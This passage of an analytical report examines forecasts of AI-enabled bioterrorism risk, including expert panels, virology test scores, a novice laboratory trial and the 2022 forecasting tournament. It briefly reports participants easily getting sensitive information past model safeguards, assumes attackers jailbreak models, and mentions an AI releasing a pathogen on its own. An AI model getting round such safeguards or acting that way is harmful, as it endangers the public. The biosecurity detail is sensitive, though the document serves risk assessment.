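The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but they had read his figures first and may have anchored on them, that is, given estimates close to numbers they had already seen. Righetti acknowledges that showing reviewers his detailed argument let them criticise it but made their estimates less independent. FRI's respondents answered without seeing his estimates, so they had less information but were not anchored to his figures.

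The reviewers also depended on the earlier survey. Righetti used its results as one source for his estimates of laboratory success, persistence and intent, and his superforecasters had taken part in it. If the survey's respondents were badly wrong about how many novices could make a virus, the error could have reached the reviewers through his draft. The panel and the survey should therefore not count as independent confirmations.

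Reviewers' disagreements with Righetti are more informative than their agreements, since anchoring pulls their estimates toward his. For some parameters, two reviewers gave ranges that did not overlap, even though both had read the same draft. The median superforecaster's range for the rate at which science graduates would try was about three times as high as Righetti's. Because the reviewers ended up below his estimate of the AI scenario, their estimates might have been lower still if they hadn't seen it. A simple test for anchoring would be to give half of a panel a draft with figures ten times higher and compare the two halves' answers.

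### Why the deaths hardly rose

The experts' median estimate of the risk tripled, from 0.2% to 0.6%, but their median for expected deaths rose only from 5,000 to 7,000. If epidemics were as deadly as before, expected deaths should also have tripled, to 15,000. Dividing expected deaths by the risk suggests that the average epidemic would kill 2.5 million people without the AI coach and 1.2 million with it, which makes little sense because nothing in the scenario makes epidemics milder.

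The likely reason is again that the medians come from different people. In this invented example, each expert thinks epidemics are equally deadly with and without the AI coach:

| | Deaths if an epidemic occurs | Yearly risk | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 0.5 million | 0.05% → 0.6% | 250 → 3,000 |
| Expert B | 2.5 million | 0.2% → 0.28% | 5,000 → 7,000 |
| Expert C | 5 million | 1% → 2% | 50,000 → 100,000 |
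| Median | 2.5 million | 0.2% → 0.6% | 5,000 → 7,000 |

The medians match the published ones exactly. The median risk with the AI coach comes from Expert A, but both medians for deaths come from Expert B. In the real answers, a single reviewer's numbers may also not multiply consistently, because reviewers gave their final estimates of risk and of deaths separately.

This affects any calculation of what a safeguard is worth. Multiplying the 0.4 percentage point rise in the experts' forecast by 2.5 million deaths gives 10,000 extra deaths a year, while subtracting one median death forecast from the other gives 2,000.

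Righetti's own death figures have a related problem. He expects an epidemic to kill 2.5 million people, and 0.15% of that is 3,750, but he reports 2,000 expected deaths a year. The 2,000 appears to be the median of his simulations, while "expected deaths" normally means the average, which would be several times higher. The figures probably differ because his range for deaths is very lopsided, with a median of about 1 million and an average pulled up to 2.5 million by the worst cases.

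### The same idea in cybersecurity

Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, tried to connect AI test scores to one step of a risk model. The model, which also had six steps, described a criminal group attacking a large company, and they asked experts only about the step in which the group creates and installs malware. The test was Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, each listed with the time the fastest human team took to solve it.

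The researchers picked five exercises, which had taken the fastest teams between 7 minutes and five and a half hours. For each, they asked cybersecurity experts how likely the group would be to succeed if that exercise were the hardest its AI model could solve. Experts had 7.5 minutes to answer alone, 5 to discuss and 2.5 to revise. They started from a 25% chance of success for a group without AI, an estimate professional forecasters had given in another study. The experts' estimates rose to 30–35% for the models of the time, and to 40–65% for a model that could solve the hardest exercises.

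Seven people answered all the questions, but Murray and colleagues excluded two who had misunderstood them, so the estimates for the harder exercises come from five people in two discussion groups. On the fourth exercise, the three people in one group gave final estimates of 55%, 60% and 60%, and thought that a model able to solve such exercises would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The two people in the other group both gave a final estimate of 33%, and thought that real attacks are much messier than self-contained puzzles.

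Discussion changed some estimates substantially. On the fourth exercise, one expert went from 40% to 55% after talking to two colleagues who had said 55% and 60%. On the first exercise, an expert in the other group went from 75% to 30%. That drop may have come from clearing up a misunderstanding, but the records don't show whether either expert was persuaded or just deferred to the others. Some participants also felt pressure to raise their estimate each time because the exercises came in order of difficulty. Presenting them in random order would remove that pressure.

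Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap". The gap is smaller for the laboratory step in Righetti's model, because his scenario starts from a trial in which science graduates try to make a virus, and the trial's result goes almost directly into the model. The gap remains wide for steps such as estimating how many people would attempt an attack.

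Murray and colleagues also told their experts to assume that the criminals could already use the model, either by jailbreaking it or by having its weights. This assumption separates the chance that attackers get access to a model from how much the model helps them. Neither panel estimated the chance of access, which a mandate to secure model weights would lower.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) extends the approach to every parameter in a risk model. Experts estimate each parameter at five levels of AI capability, first alone and then after a group discussion. A model with 20 parameters would need 100 estimates in each round, each with a range, so the experts work at their own pace over a longer period.

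## Checking the forecasts against tests and a laboratory trial

Nobody can yet check the forecasts of a large epidemic in 2028, but FRI's participants also made forecasts that researchers could check within months. The 2025 panel estimated when AI would match expert virologists on a written test, and the later panel estimated how well novices with AI would do in a laboratory. AI matched the virologists years earlier than most of the 2025 panel expected, but the novices did much worse than the later panel expected.

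### AI passed the virology test early

After collecting the forecasts, Williams and colleagues tested existing models and found that AI had already matched the top virology team, which most participants had not expected until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also met another of the survey's conditions, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected the survey's capabilities to arrive between 2030 and 2040.

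The table gives scores from SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* and, for GPT-5.5, from a test that SecureBio ran in April 2026 on a version OpenAI had not yet released.

| | Score on the VCT | Share of individual virologists it beat |
|---|---|---|
| Expert virologists (average) | 22.1% | |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 version | 33.6% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | 81% |
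| o3 | 43.8% | 94% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | 52.0% | all |

The models answered the whole test, but each virologist answered only questions in their own specialities. The last column is fairer because it compares a model with each virologist only on the questions that virologist answered.

Part of the participants' error was in judging how good AI already was. Google released Gemini 1.5 Pro, the first model to beat the median virologist, in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. By the time the participants answered, anyone could use a chatbot that did better than three quarters of the virologists. The survey asked about a team of virologists, not an individual. Participants had seen no scores, so they had to guess AI's current ability as well as how fast it would improve.

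Newer models have passed the threshold by a wider margin. The GPT-5.5 version scored higher than every virologist who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* gives a higher range for the latest models, 55% to 61%, and describes them as about equal to teams of top virologists. The difference may come from the version of the test, since SecureBio scores models separately on the full set, which includes questions with images, and on the text-only questions.

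FRI's comparison put o3 level with the top human team, which would mean AI met the condition in 2025. If the best human teams score between 55% and 61%, o3 fell short of them and AI met the condition only in 2026. Either date is years earlier than most participants expected.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found that models had near-perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge, but not on the VCT.

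Most participants expected AI to pass the test years later than it did, which casts doubt on the 0.3% baseline. This error doesn't test the 1.5% forecast, which assumed AI had already passed.

### The laboratory trial

A model's high score on a written test does not show whether a beginner can turn its answers into working experiments. Active Site tested this in a trial with 153 people from the Boston area between June and August 2025 (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from biological subjects, so "novice" here means someone with little laboratory experience, not necessarily someone who knows little biology.

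The trial randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone first had safety training and four hours of training in how to use language models. They then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory, where staff gave them goals but no technical instruction. The AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain a poor result.

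The five tasks were pipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, production of a virus not known to cause disease, and RNA measurement. Hong and colleagues treated cell culture, cloning and virus production as the core tasks, and before the trial began they registered completion of all three as its main outcome. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

| Outcome | AI and internet | Internet only | p-value |
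|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this favourable to AI if AI made no difference. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The result in the bottom row is significant, but it leaves out the 25 people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on several tasks, which makes it more likely that one p-value would be low by chance. The AI group also finished cell culture about six days sooner, so AI probably did help with that task.

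### What the trial can and cannot show

The main result comes from nine people, four in one group and five in the other. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubling it.

The trial provides much better evidence about how often novices succeed at all. Four of the 77 people succeeded, and a standard calculation gives a range of about 2% to 13% for the true success rate among similar novices with these models. It is therefore very unlikely that a quarter of such novices could have done the core tasks in eight weeks, whatever the effect of AI.

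Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, and chose the number of participants to give a 90% chance of detecting a gap that large. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%.

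Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed tasks to differ in difficulty and people to differ in skill. They estimated that AI makes a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If the model's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies in that range. They put the probability that AI helps at all at 85.5%. For the core tasks, the estimated ratio was a little lower, at 1.32.

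These estimates are weaker evidence than the registered outcome because Hong and colleagues added the analysis after seeing that completion rates were low. The pooled figure also depends more on the easier tasks, since few people succeeded at cloning, virus production or RNA measurement. It is an estimate of how much AI helps with a single task, so multiplying the risk of an epidemic by 1.42 would be a mistake.

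The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because the steps come in sequence and a group that gets ahead early in a task will tend to stay ahead. Hong and colleagues estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. Some of the people who got further might have finished with more time.

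The novices often failed to get useful help from the models. Two in five never uploaded an image, although showing the model a photograph of a failing experiment is an obvious way to ask for help. Those who used the models more did no better at cell culture than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Between the second and eighth weeks, the AI users became less convinced that AI was helping them, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Joe Torres, a co-author of the trial, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

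Some features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. Active Site supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified the cloning, and let participants do each task separately instead of taking one product from start to finish. Other features made it harder. Participants worked four hours a day for eight weeks and could not study the techniques at home or ask anyone for help. An attacker could spend a year on the work, and might be more determined than a student paid by the hour. It is hard to say which set of differences matters more.

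Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, discusses its limits in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Given the result, he thinks the risk is lower than most experts had inferred from written tests. But he warns that such trials may understate what AI can do, because their results depend on the user's skill with the model as well as the model itself, and people may take months to learn to use a model well. The trial also covered only novices. Righetti argues that researchers should start designing trials of whether AI helps teams of experts, though these would be harder to run.

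The trial also took four people more than a year to set up and run, at a cost of $1.9 million. Righetti counts four new frontier models that companies launched while it was running, and by the time Hong and colleagues published the results, many users had stopped using the models tested. Righetti proposes running trials about every six months and using them to check whether the quicker written tests measure anything that matters.

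### What forecasters predicted

FRI asked its 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the main outcome before they knew the result. The table shows the median predictions that Parry and colleagues report. The last column divides the prediction with AI by the prediction without it.

| | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
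| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 participants | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

All three groups overestimated how often the novices would succeed with AI. The superforecasters predicted about three times the actual success rate, and the virologists nearly eight times. The biosecurity experts' predictions fell between the two.

The superforecasters were better at judging how hard laboratory work is for a beginner, but the virologists came closest on how much AI would multiply success. The virologists' ratio of 1.3 matches the pooled estimate for the core tasks, while the superforecasters expected AI to double the rate. Both forecast ratios are ratios of medians, not medians of individual forecasters' ratios. A virologist who has taught many students may know how little a written explanation helps but forget how long it took to learn the basics.

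The trial's designers also overestimated how well novices would do on the core tasks. Although they had consulted experts and run pilot tests, their planning figures for these tasks were higher than the median forecast of FRI's panel. But more novices than they expected succeeded at cell culture without AI. Experts apparently found it hard to judge which parts of their work a beginner would find difficult.

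The evidence that superforecasters are better at this kind of question is thin. FRI compared the groups' predictions with t-tests, which estimate how often a gap this large would arise by chance:

| Comparison | Median predictions | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists and everyone else, with AI | 40% and 20% | 0.065 |
| Virologists and everyone else, internet only | 30% and 10% | 0.179 |
| Superforecasters and all experts, with AI | 16.2% and 40% | 0.239 |
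| Superforecasters and all experts, internet only | 8.2% and 20% | 0.727 |

None of the p-values is below 0.05. The last one is surprising given medians of 8.2% and 20%, but a t-test compares averages, and a few very high superforecaster answers could have brought the averages close together.

FRI also used a bootstrap, which draws thousands of new random samples from the existing answers, to test how often a pattern holds. In more than 75% of the draws, the superforecasters had the lowest medians for both groups of novices, followed by the biosecurity experts and then the virologists. Chance alone would produce this order far less often, since three groups can be ordered in six ways. FRI calls the ordering robust, which slightly overstates the result because the ordering may have failed in up to a quarter of the draws.

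All 77 people were also predicting the same trial, and a single result is weak evidence of who would do better next time. If novices had happened to find cloning easy, the virologists would have looked like the best forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament that resolved by mid-2025.

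*Forecasting Social Science*, an analysis of 53,298 forecasts about 100 research projects, concludes that forecasters overestimate the effects of interventions on average, although their average forecast still predicts the real effect quite well. Shrinking every forecast of what AI will do to correct for this would have made the forecasts about the VCT worse, because participants there underestimated AI.

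### How far the risk forecasts moved

Three months after the first round, 65 of the 77 participants answered again, this time knowing the trial's results and the others' forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their forecast of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

FRI also looked at the 15 people who were most accurate on 12 questions about the trial. Ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none was a virologist. Their median forecast of an outbreak was 0.18% in the first round and 0.10% in the second. This may mean that people who understand laboratory work better see less risk, but the gap between 0.18% and 0.3% is much smaller than the spread of answers within each group.

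Participants cut their forecasts of what novices could do by much more than they cut their forecasts of an outbreak. Their answers about future trials suggest why. FRI asked them to imagine a repeat in 2026 with newer models and the same tasks:

| Share of the AI group that completes the core tasks | Median forecast of an outbreak in 2028 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25%, with 5% in the internet-only group | 0.7% |
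| 50% | 1.3% |

A fivefold increase in novices' success roughly doubled the forecast. Between the top two rows, each extra percentage point of success adds 0.02 percentage points of risk. If that line is extended to a success rate of zero, the risk is still 0.2%. At a success rate of 50%, the line gives 1.2%, close to the 1.3% that participants forecast.

On this reading, about two thirds of the 0.3% would come from accidents, trained scientists and governments, so it would not depend on whether novices can complete these tasks. This is a rough calculation from three medians, but it explains why a trial of novices changed the forecasts so little.

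It doesn't explain everything. Before the results came out, the median participant expected 27% of the AI group to succeed, which on the same line means a risk of about 0.7%, but the median forecast at that point was 0.3%. One reason could be that the medians came from different people. Another could be that 25% in 2026, after 5% in 2025, would mean AI had improved very fast, which is more alarming than the same figure in a first trial. People may also react more strongly to a result they are told to imagine than to one they already expect.

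After seeing the results, participants expected slow progress. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% if it were repeated in 2030. Half of them gave between 6% and 7.5% for 2026, a surprisingly narrow range given that nobody knew how much better the new models would be. The 5.2% they had just seen probably anchored their forecasts. They had also seen one another's forecasts, which tends to bring answers together whether or not the group is right.

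### What became of the 1.5% forecast

FRI began collecting the later panel's forecasts four months after o3's result. Their median, 0.3%, is hard to reconcile with the 1.5% that the earlier experts had forecast if an AI achieved that result, especially since the later survey defined the event more broadly, which should have raised its forecast.

A change of panel could account for some of this. The second panel would have had to start at 0.06% to reach 0.3% after a fivefold rise. That is possible, given how widely people disagree, but it would be a fifth of the first panel's baseline, and FRI described the superforecasters in the 2025 survey as giving similar answers to the experts. Sampling luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because three quarters of the second panel answered 1% or less, below the 1.5% that the experts had given for a world in which AI had passed the test.

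The remaining possibility is that participants thought the VCT mattered less than the earlier experts had assumed. The second panel did not doubt that AI would help in a laboratory. It gave 0.3% even though its median member expected AI to more than double the novices' success rate. If the panel discounted the VCT, it more likely did so because it thought novices' skill was only a small part of the risk, which fits the calculation above.

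New safeguards may also have mattered. During 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their protections because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little training to make biological weapons. But the earlier experts had expected a package that went well beyond these measures to bring the risk close to the baseline, so the companies' measures probably achieved only part of that reduction.

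The explanation that applies most widely is that participants imagined other advances alongside the test result when they gave the conditional forecast of 1.5%. Someone who reads that o3 has matched the virologists learns of only one test result, and already knows the state of the rest of the world. The trial forecasts showed a similar gap. Participants gave 0.7% when told to suppose that 25% of novices had succeeded, but 0.3% when they merely expected about that many to succeed.

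The drop from 0.3% to 0.2% after the trial is better evidence of how people revise their forecasts than any comparison between the two surveys, because the same 65 people answered both times. Nobody has published forecasts from the same people before and after the VCT result, so the 1.5% is weak evidence of what experts thought the risk was after AI passed the test.

### Large gains on a computer

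A study that tested novices at a computer found a much larger effect than the trial did. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had scores from experts who had used the internet but no AI, and the novices with AI beat the experts on three of them.

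| | Computer-based study | Laboratory trial |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 57 | 153 |
| What they did | Answered questions, designed and wrote code | Carried out experiments |
| Estimated gain from AI | 4.16 times as accurate | 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task |
| 95% interval | 2.63 to 6.87 | 0.74 to 2.62 |

The two intervals do not quite overlap, but the studies measured different things, so the gap does not mean that either study is wrong. A model can give a novice most of a written answer, but the novice still has to do the laboratory work.

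The evidence from the computer-based study is also weaker than its large effect suggests. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy did all the multiple-choice and short written work over two months, alternating between working with and without AI. Another 47, with technical training, did the coding problems, usually one each. Some participants in both groups had tested AI models before, unlike ordinary novices. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison with them may overstate the novices' ability.

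In these studies, people got less out of AI than it could provide. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, the models alone often did better than the novices using them. According to the Hindustan Times article, the novices scored 28% on the VCT with AI, compared with the experts' 22%, while o3 alone had scored 43.8%. The Active Site participants faced the same difficulty in the laboratory, where a wrong instruction can waste days of work rather than lose one mark.

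About nine in ten of the computer study's participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information from the models despite the safeguards. This suggests that an attacker would often have got the same help from an ordinary public model as the trial's participants got from models without filters. The evidence is limited to self-reports from work on test questions in 2025.

### Whether newer models would change the result

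No published trial on this scale has yet tested 2026 models with novices in a laboratory. The closest substitute is a review of the first trial's records, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans for SecureBio and the research organisation RAND. They read the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave incorrect advice. For the cloning task, mid-2025 models recommended the wrong materials and method, while 2026 models recommended the right ones.

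If novices in the trial failed mainly because they lacked tacit knowledge, the practical know-how people usually pick up by doing the work, better models should help only a little, and the forecast of 7% for a 2026 repeat looks sensible. If they failed mainly because the AI's advice was wrong, a model that gives the right advice could raise the success rate a good deal. The trial's cloning data give some support to the second explanation, because participants with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others but asked for the correct ones at about the same rate.

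The cell culture result is also evidence against a large tacit-knowledge barrier. More than half the novices mastered that task without AI, although specialists had expected it to depend heavily on learning from a mentor. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak argue that the simplest route to misusing biology needs only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity professionals risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience for protection. They work at SecureBio, which built the VCT and has reason to think what the test measures is important.

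The 2026 models gave better answers to the questions that the 2025 participants had asked, but nobody knows whether a novice would have asked for the right thing, followed the answer or noticed when something went wrong at the next step. Virus production and cloning both had low completion rates, so a novice who gets past one may still fail at the other. A repeat of the trial would show whether the true figure is nearer the 7% that the median forecaster expects or the 25% at which the same forecasters would raise their estimate of the outbreak risk to 0.7%.

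## Where experts and superforecasters disagree

Superforecasters expected fewer novices to succeed in the laboratory trial than biosecurity experts and virologists did. Experts and superforecasters had been much further apart three years earlier, in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, on the chance that a disease would kill a large part of humanity by 2100. The tournament ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its figures are too old to use as current estimates, but no later FRI exercise asked both groups about such extreme outcomes.

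### The 2022 tournament

FRI kept the most extreme questions about disease out of the tournament's main rounds because it feared that discussing them and writing down the reasoning might produce dangerous information. Participants instead answered these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, within five years, and extinction as a world population below 5,000.

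The table gives the medians that Williams reports. The figures for catastrophe and extinction come from the survey after the tournament. Those for a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity come from the main rounds, where participants did argue with one another.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts | Experts' median divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity in five years | 4% | 10.25% | 2.6 |
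| Engineered pathogen causes a catastrophe | 0.8% | 3% | 3.8 |
| Engineered pathogen causes extinction | 0.01% | 1% | 100 |
| Natural pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity in five years | 3.63% | 8.14% | 2.2 |
| Natural pathogen causes a catastrophe | 1% | 0.85% | 0.9 |
| Natural pathogen causes extinction | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 5.6 |

"Natural" here means not genetically engineered, so an ordinary virus that leaked from a laboratory seems to belong in the last three rows.

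For engineered pathogens, experts and superforecasters disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. Their median forecasts of a catastrophe differed by less than a factor of four. Dividing each group's median extinction forecast by its median catastrophe forecast gives the implied chance that an engineered catastrophe would end in extinction, which is about one in three for the experts and one in 80 for the superforecasters. Those chances differ by a factor of about 27. Ratios of medians can mislead, but this difference is probably large enough for the conclusion to hold.

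The expert forecasts come from very few people. Fourteen of the tournament's 80 experts specialised in biological risk, and only seven of them completed the final survey, compared with 73 of the 89 superforecasters. With seven answers, the median is the fourth-highest, and the standard method for calculating a 95% confidence interval for the median gives a range that spans all seven. Eight of the original 14 were graduate students. The others included policy researchers, two medical doctors and a professor.

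The two groups' forecasts also diverged during the tournament. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from an engineered pathogen fell about tenfold between the two surveys, while the experts' rose slightly. Williams found the same pattern among people who completed both surveys, so experts dropping out did not cause it. But both groups thought disease was less likely to cause extinction than AI or nuclear weapons.

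### Attacks the experts thought less likely

Participants also forecast how many outbreaks and attacks of particular kinds would happen by 2050. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters about the deadliest attacks.

| Expected number by 2050 | Superforecasters | Biorisk experts |
|---|---|---|
| Escapes from a laboratory that kill at least 1,000 people | 0.68 | 0.5 |
| Bioweapon attacks that kill more than 1,000 people | 2 | 3.4 |
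| Bioweapon attacks that kill more than 100,000 people | 0.19 | 0 |

The numbers can be fractions because the cause of an outbreak is often unclear. An outbreak that a panel later judged 30% likely to have come from a laboratory would count as 0.3 escapes. The figures for attacks are the median for states plus the median for everyone else.

The experts' answers are hard to reconcile. Their median forecast was that no bioweapon attack would kill 100,000 people by 2050, yet they gave a 3% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill at least 800 million by 2100. FRI suggests that participants may not have connected their overall estimates with their estimates for particular pathways, or that the experts may have had in mind a pathway FRI did not ask about, such as an AI system releasing a pathogen on its own.

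Three other things could have contributed. The catastrophe question covered an extra fifty years, so someone who expected the danger to come late in the century could give both answers without contradiction. An engineered pathogen could also escape by accident, but the experts expected slightly fewer escapes than the superforecasters did, so they would have had to think each escape much more dangerous for this to matter. The experts may also have answered with the most likely whole number. Someone who sees a 10% chance of one such attack should answer 0.1, but the most likely number of attacks is zero. The superforecasters' median for attacks by groups other than states was 0.038, so at least some of them gave fractional answers.

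The experts expected observers to believe that 10.5 countries had bioweapons programmes by 2050, compared with the superforecasters' 7, and they were surer about Russia and North Korea. But the median superforecaster expected 30% of a panel of specialists to conclude that the United States had such a programme, compared with 8.5% for the median expert.

### The gap in later surveys

The two groups' medians in 2022 and 2025 show no steady trend:

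| Exercise | Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 tournament | Extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 2022 tournament | Catastrophe from an engineered pathogen by 2100 | 0.8% | 3% |
| 2025 survey on AI and epidemics | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028 | Similar to the experts | 0.3% |
| 2025 survey on the laboratory trial | Share of novices with AI who complete the core tasks | 16% | 40% |

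The 2022 and 2025 forecasts don't show that experts and superforecasters moved closer together on biological risk, because the questions covered different events. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people, the subject of the 2025 question, is thousands of times smaller than the tournament's catastrophe, and the two groups were already fairly close on the tournament's less extreme events. The superforecasters' 2022 forecast of 0.19 large attacks by 2050 works out at about 0.7% a year, which is higher than the 0.3% that Williams and colleagues report for the median expert in 2025. However, the 2025 question counted only epidemics, while the 2022 question would also have counted a wartime attack that never spread.

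Forecasters within a group probably disagree more about the yearly risk of an epidemic than the groups do with each other. In the survey on the laboratory trial, the middle half of the answers spanned a 200-fold range, while in the other 2025 survey the two groups had similar results. In Righetti's panel, forecasts also varied more between individuals than between types of forecaster.

The case of extinction is less clear because the medians differed 100-fold. But specialists in existential risk had already published estimates at least that far apart. Williams lists the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of 3.3% for an existential catastrophe from engineered and natural pathogens by 2120, and a 2015 estimate by Pamlin and Armstrong of 0.01% for a comparable outcome by 2115. The first estimate is 330 times the second, though the events differ slightly. Calling the 2022 split a disagreement between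 experts and superforecasters therefore makes each group sound more united than it was.

### How much history counts

The choice of historical record may explain part of the gap. For natural pathogens, most of the tournament's teams began with how often a disease had killed more than 1% of humanity within five years. They disagreed about which centuries to include and how far to trust old death counts, and their estimates ranged from 0.1% to 0.5% a year, which is equivalent to 7.5% to 32% over the 78 years to 2100.

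Both groups then lowered the figure, mostly because of modern medicine and disease surveillance. The historical rate the teams cited most often was 0.3% to 0.35% a year. The experts' median of 8.14% by 2100 implies about 0.11% a year, roughly a third of that rate, and the superforecasters' median implies 0.05%, about a sixth. The groups may have disagreed more about how much medicine has changed than about what happened in the past.

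The choice of which past events to count matters even more for attacks. Most forecasters counted only confirmed attacks that had killed enough people to meet the question's threshold, so for most questions they had no past attacks to count. For state attacks that killed at least 1,000 people, however, they usually counted Japan's use of bioweapons against China in the Second World War. Forecasters who include failed or suspected attempts start from a higher base rate.

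Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* argues that experts and superforecasters agreed where there was clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened, such as engineered pandemics. This fits the forecasts of catastrophe from natural pathogens and of how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency. It fits less well for a natural pathogen that kills 1% of humanity, where the experts' forecast was 2.2 times the superforecasters'. That is nearly the same ratio as for an engineered pathogen, even though records of natural epidemics go back centuries. A lack of past data may explain the 100-fold gap on extinction, but it can't be the only reason the groups disagreed.

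### Laboratory skill

Forecasters could also disagree because some think a beginner can learn laboratory work from written instructions and others think it takes years of hands-on practice. The 2022 teams noted disagreement about how hard it would be to engineer a sufficiently lethal virus and about whether anyone would use it successfully.

The survey on the laboratory trial allows a rough test of whether views on laboratory skill drove the forecasts of an epidemic. If they did, the people who best predicted the novices' performance should have agreed more closely with one another and given clearly different forecasts from everyone else. Parry and colleagues found that the median forecast of the 15 most accurate people was only slightly lower, and the middle half of their forecasts still ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a 70-fold range. People can evidently agree about how novices will do in a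 laboratory and still disagree about the risk of an epidemic.

Specialists with long laboratory experience also disagree among themselves. Olvera's *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, based on interviews with biosecurity professionals for the Golden Gate Institute for AI, includes two estimates of how many people in American universities have the skill and access to misuse a virus's genome. Matt Sharkey of RAND put the number at 6,000 to 10,000, around a hundred times the 40 to 70 estimated by Michael Montague of the Archimedes Network and the Quantum Biology Institute. They differed mainly over the difficulty of one technical step and over whether colleagues would notice the work.

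### Whether attackers would want a virus

Many participants in the tournament doubted that bioweapons were much use to anyone, because a virus is harder to aim than a bullet or a bomb and is difficult and expensive to develop. One forecaster wrote, "I'm struggling to see the incentive for a state" to use biological weapons on a large scale. Others replied that a country without nuclear weapons might want a deterrent, that a few people want to kill indiscriminately, and that technology might make bioweapons cheaper or easier to control.

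The practitioners Olvera interviewed make the sceptical case more fully. They say an attacker can't control when a virus spreads, and it can reach the attacker's own side. A country that vaccinated its people first would give its plans away. For almost any goal an attacker might have, guns, bombs, chemical weapons and cyberattacks are cheaper, quicker and more predictable. Olvera counts only one fatal bioterrorist attack since the 1980s, the anthrax letters of 2001. She also argues that AI makes the alternatives easier. An AI system that helps with planning and buying supplies helps a bomber as much as it helps someone who wants to make a virus, so it may not change which weapon an attacker chooses.

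Olvera's argument is strong for attackers with a political goal, and it gives good reason to doubt that attacks increase in proportion to laboratory skill. It applies less well to people who want to kill as many people as possible. Such people are rare, but the forecasts concern rare events. Transformer describes the Aum Shinrikyo cult, which killed 14 people with the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, says the cult had not worked out how and where to release it. The cult's use of a chemical supports the practitioners' view, but the case also shows that a group with money and some technical skill can set out to kill large numbers of strangers.

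Manheim also points out that the motive is rare, since "most people don't want to do terrorism". Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, quoted in Transformer, worries that AI could give the ability to people who have the motive but no expertise. Both claims can be true. If the motive is very rare but an epidemic would kill millions, the disagreement is about small numbers that nobody can observe directly.

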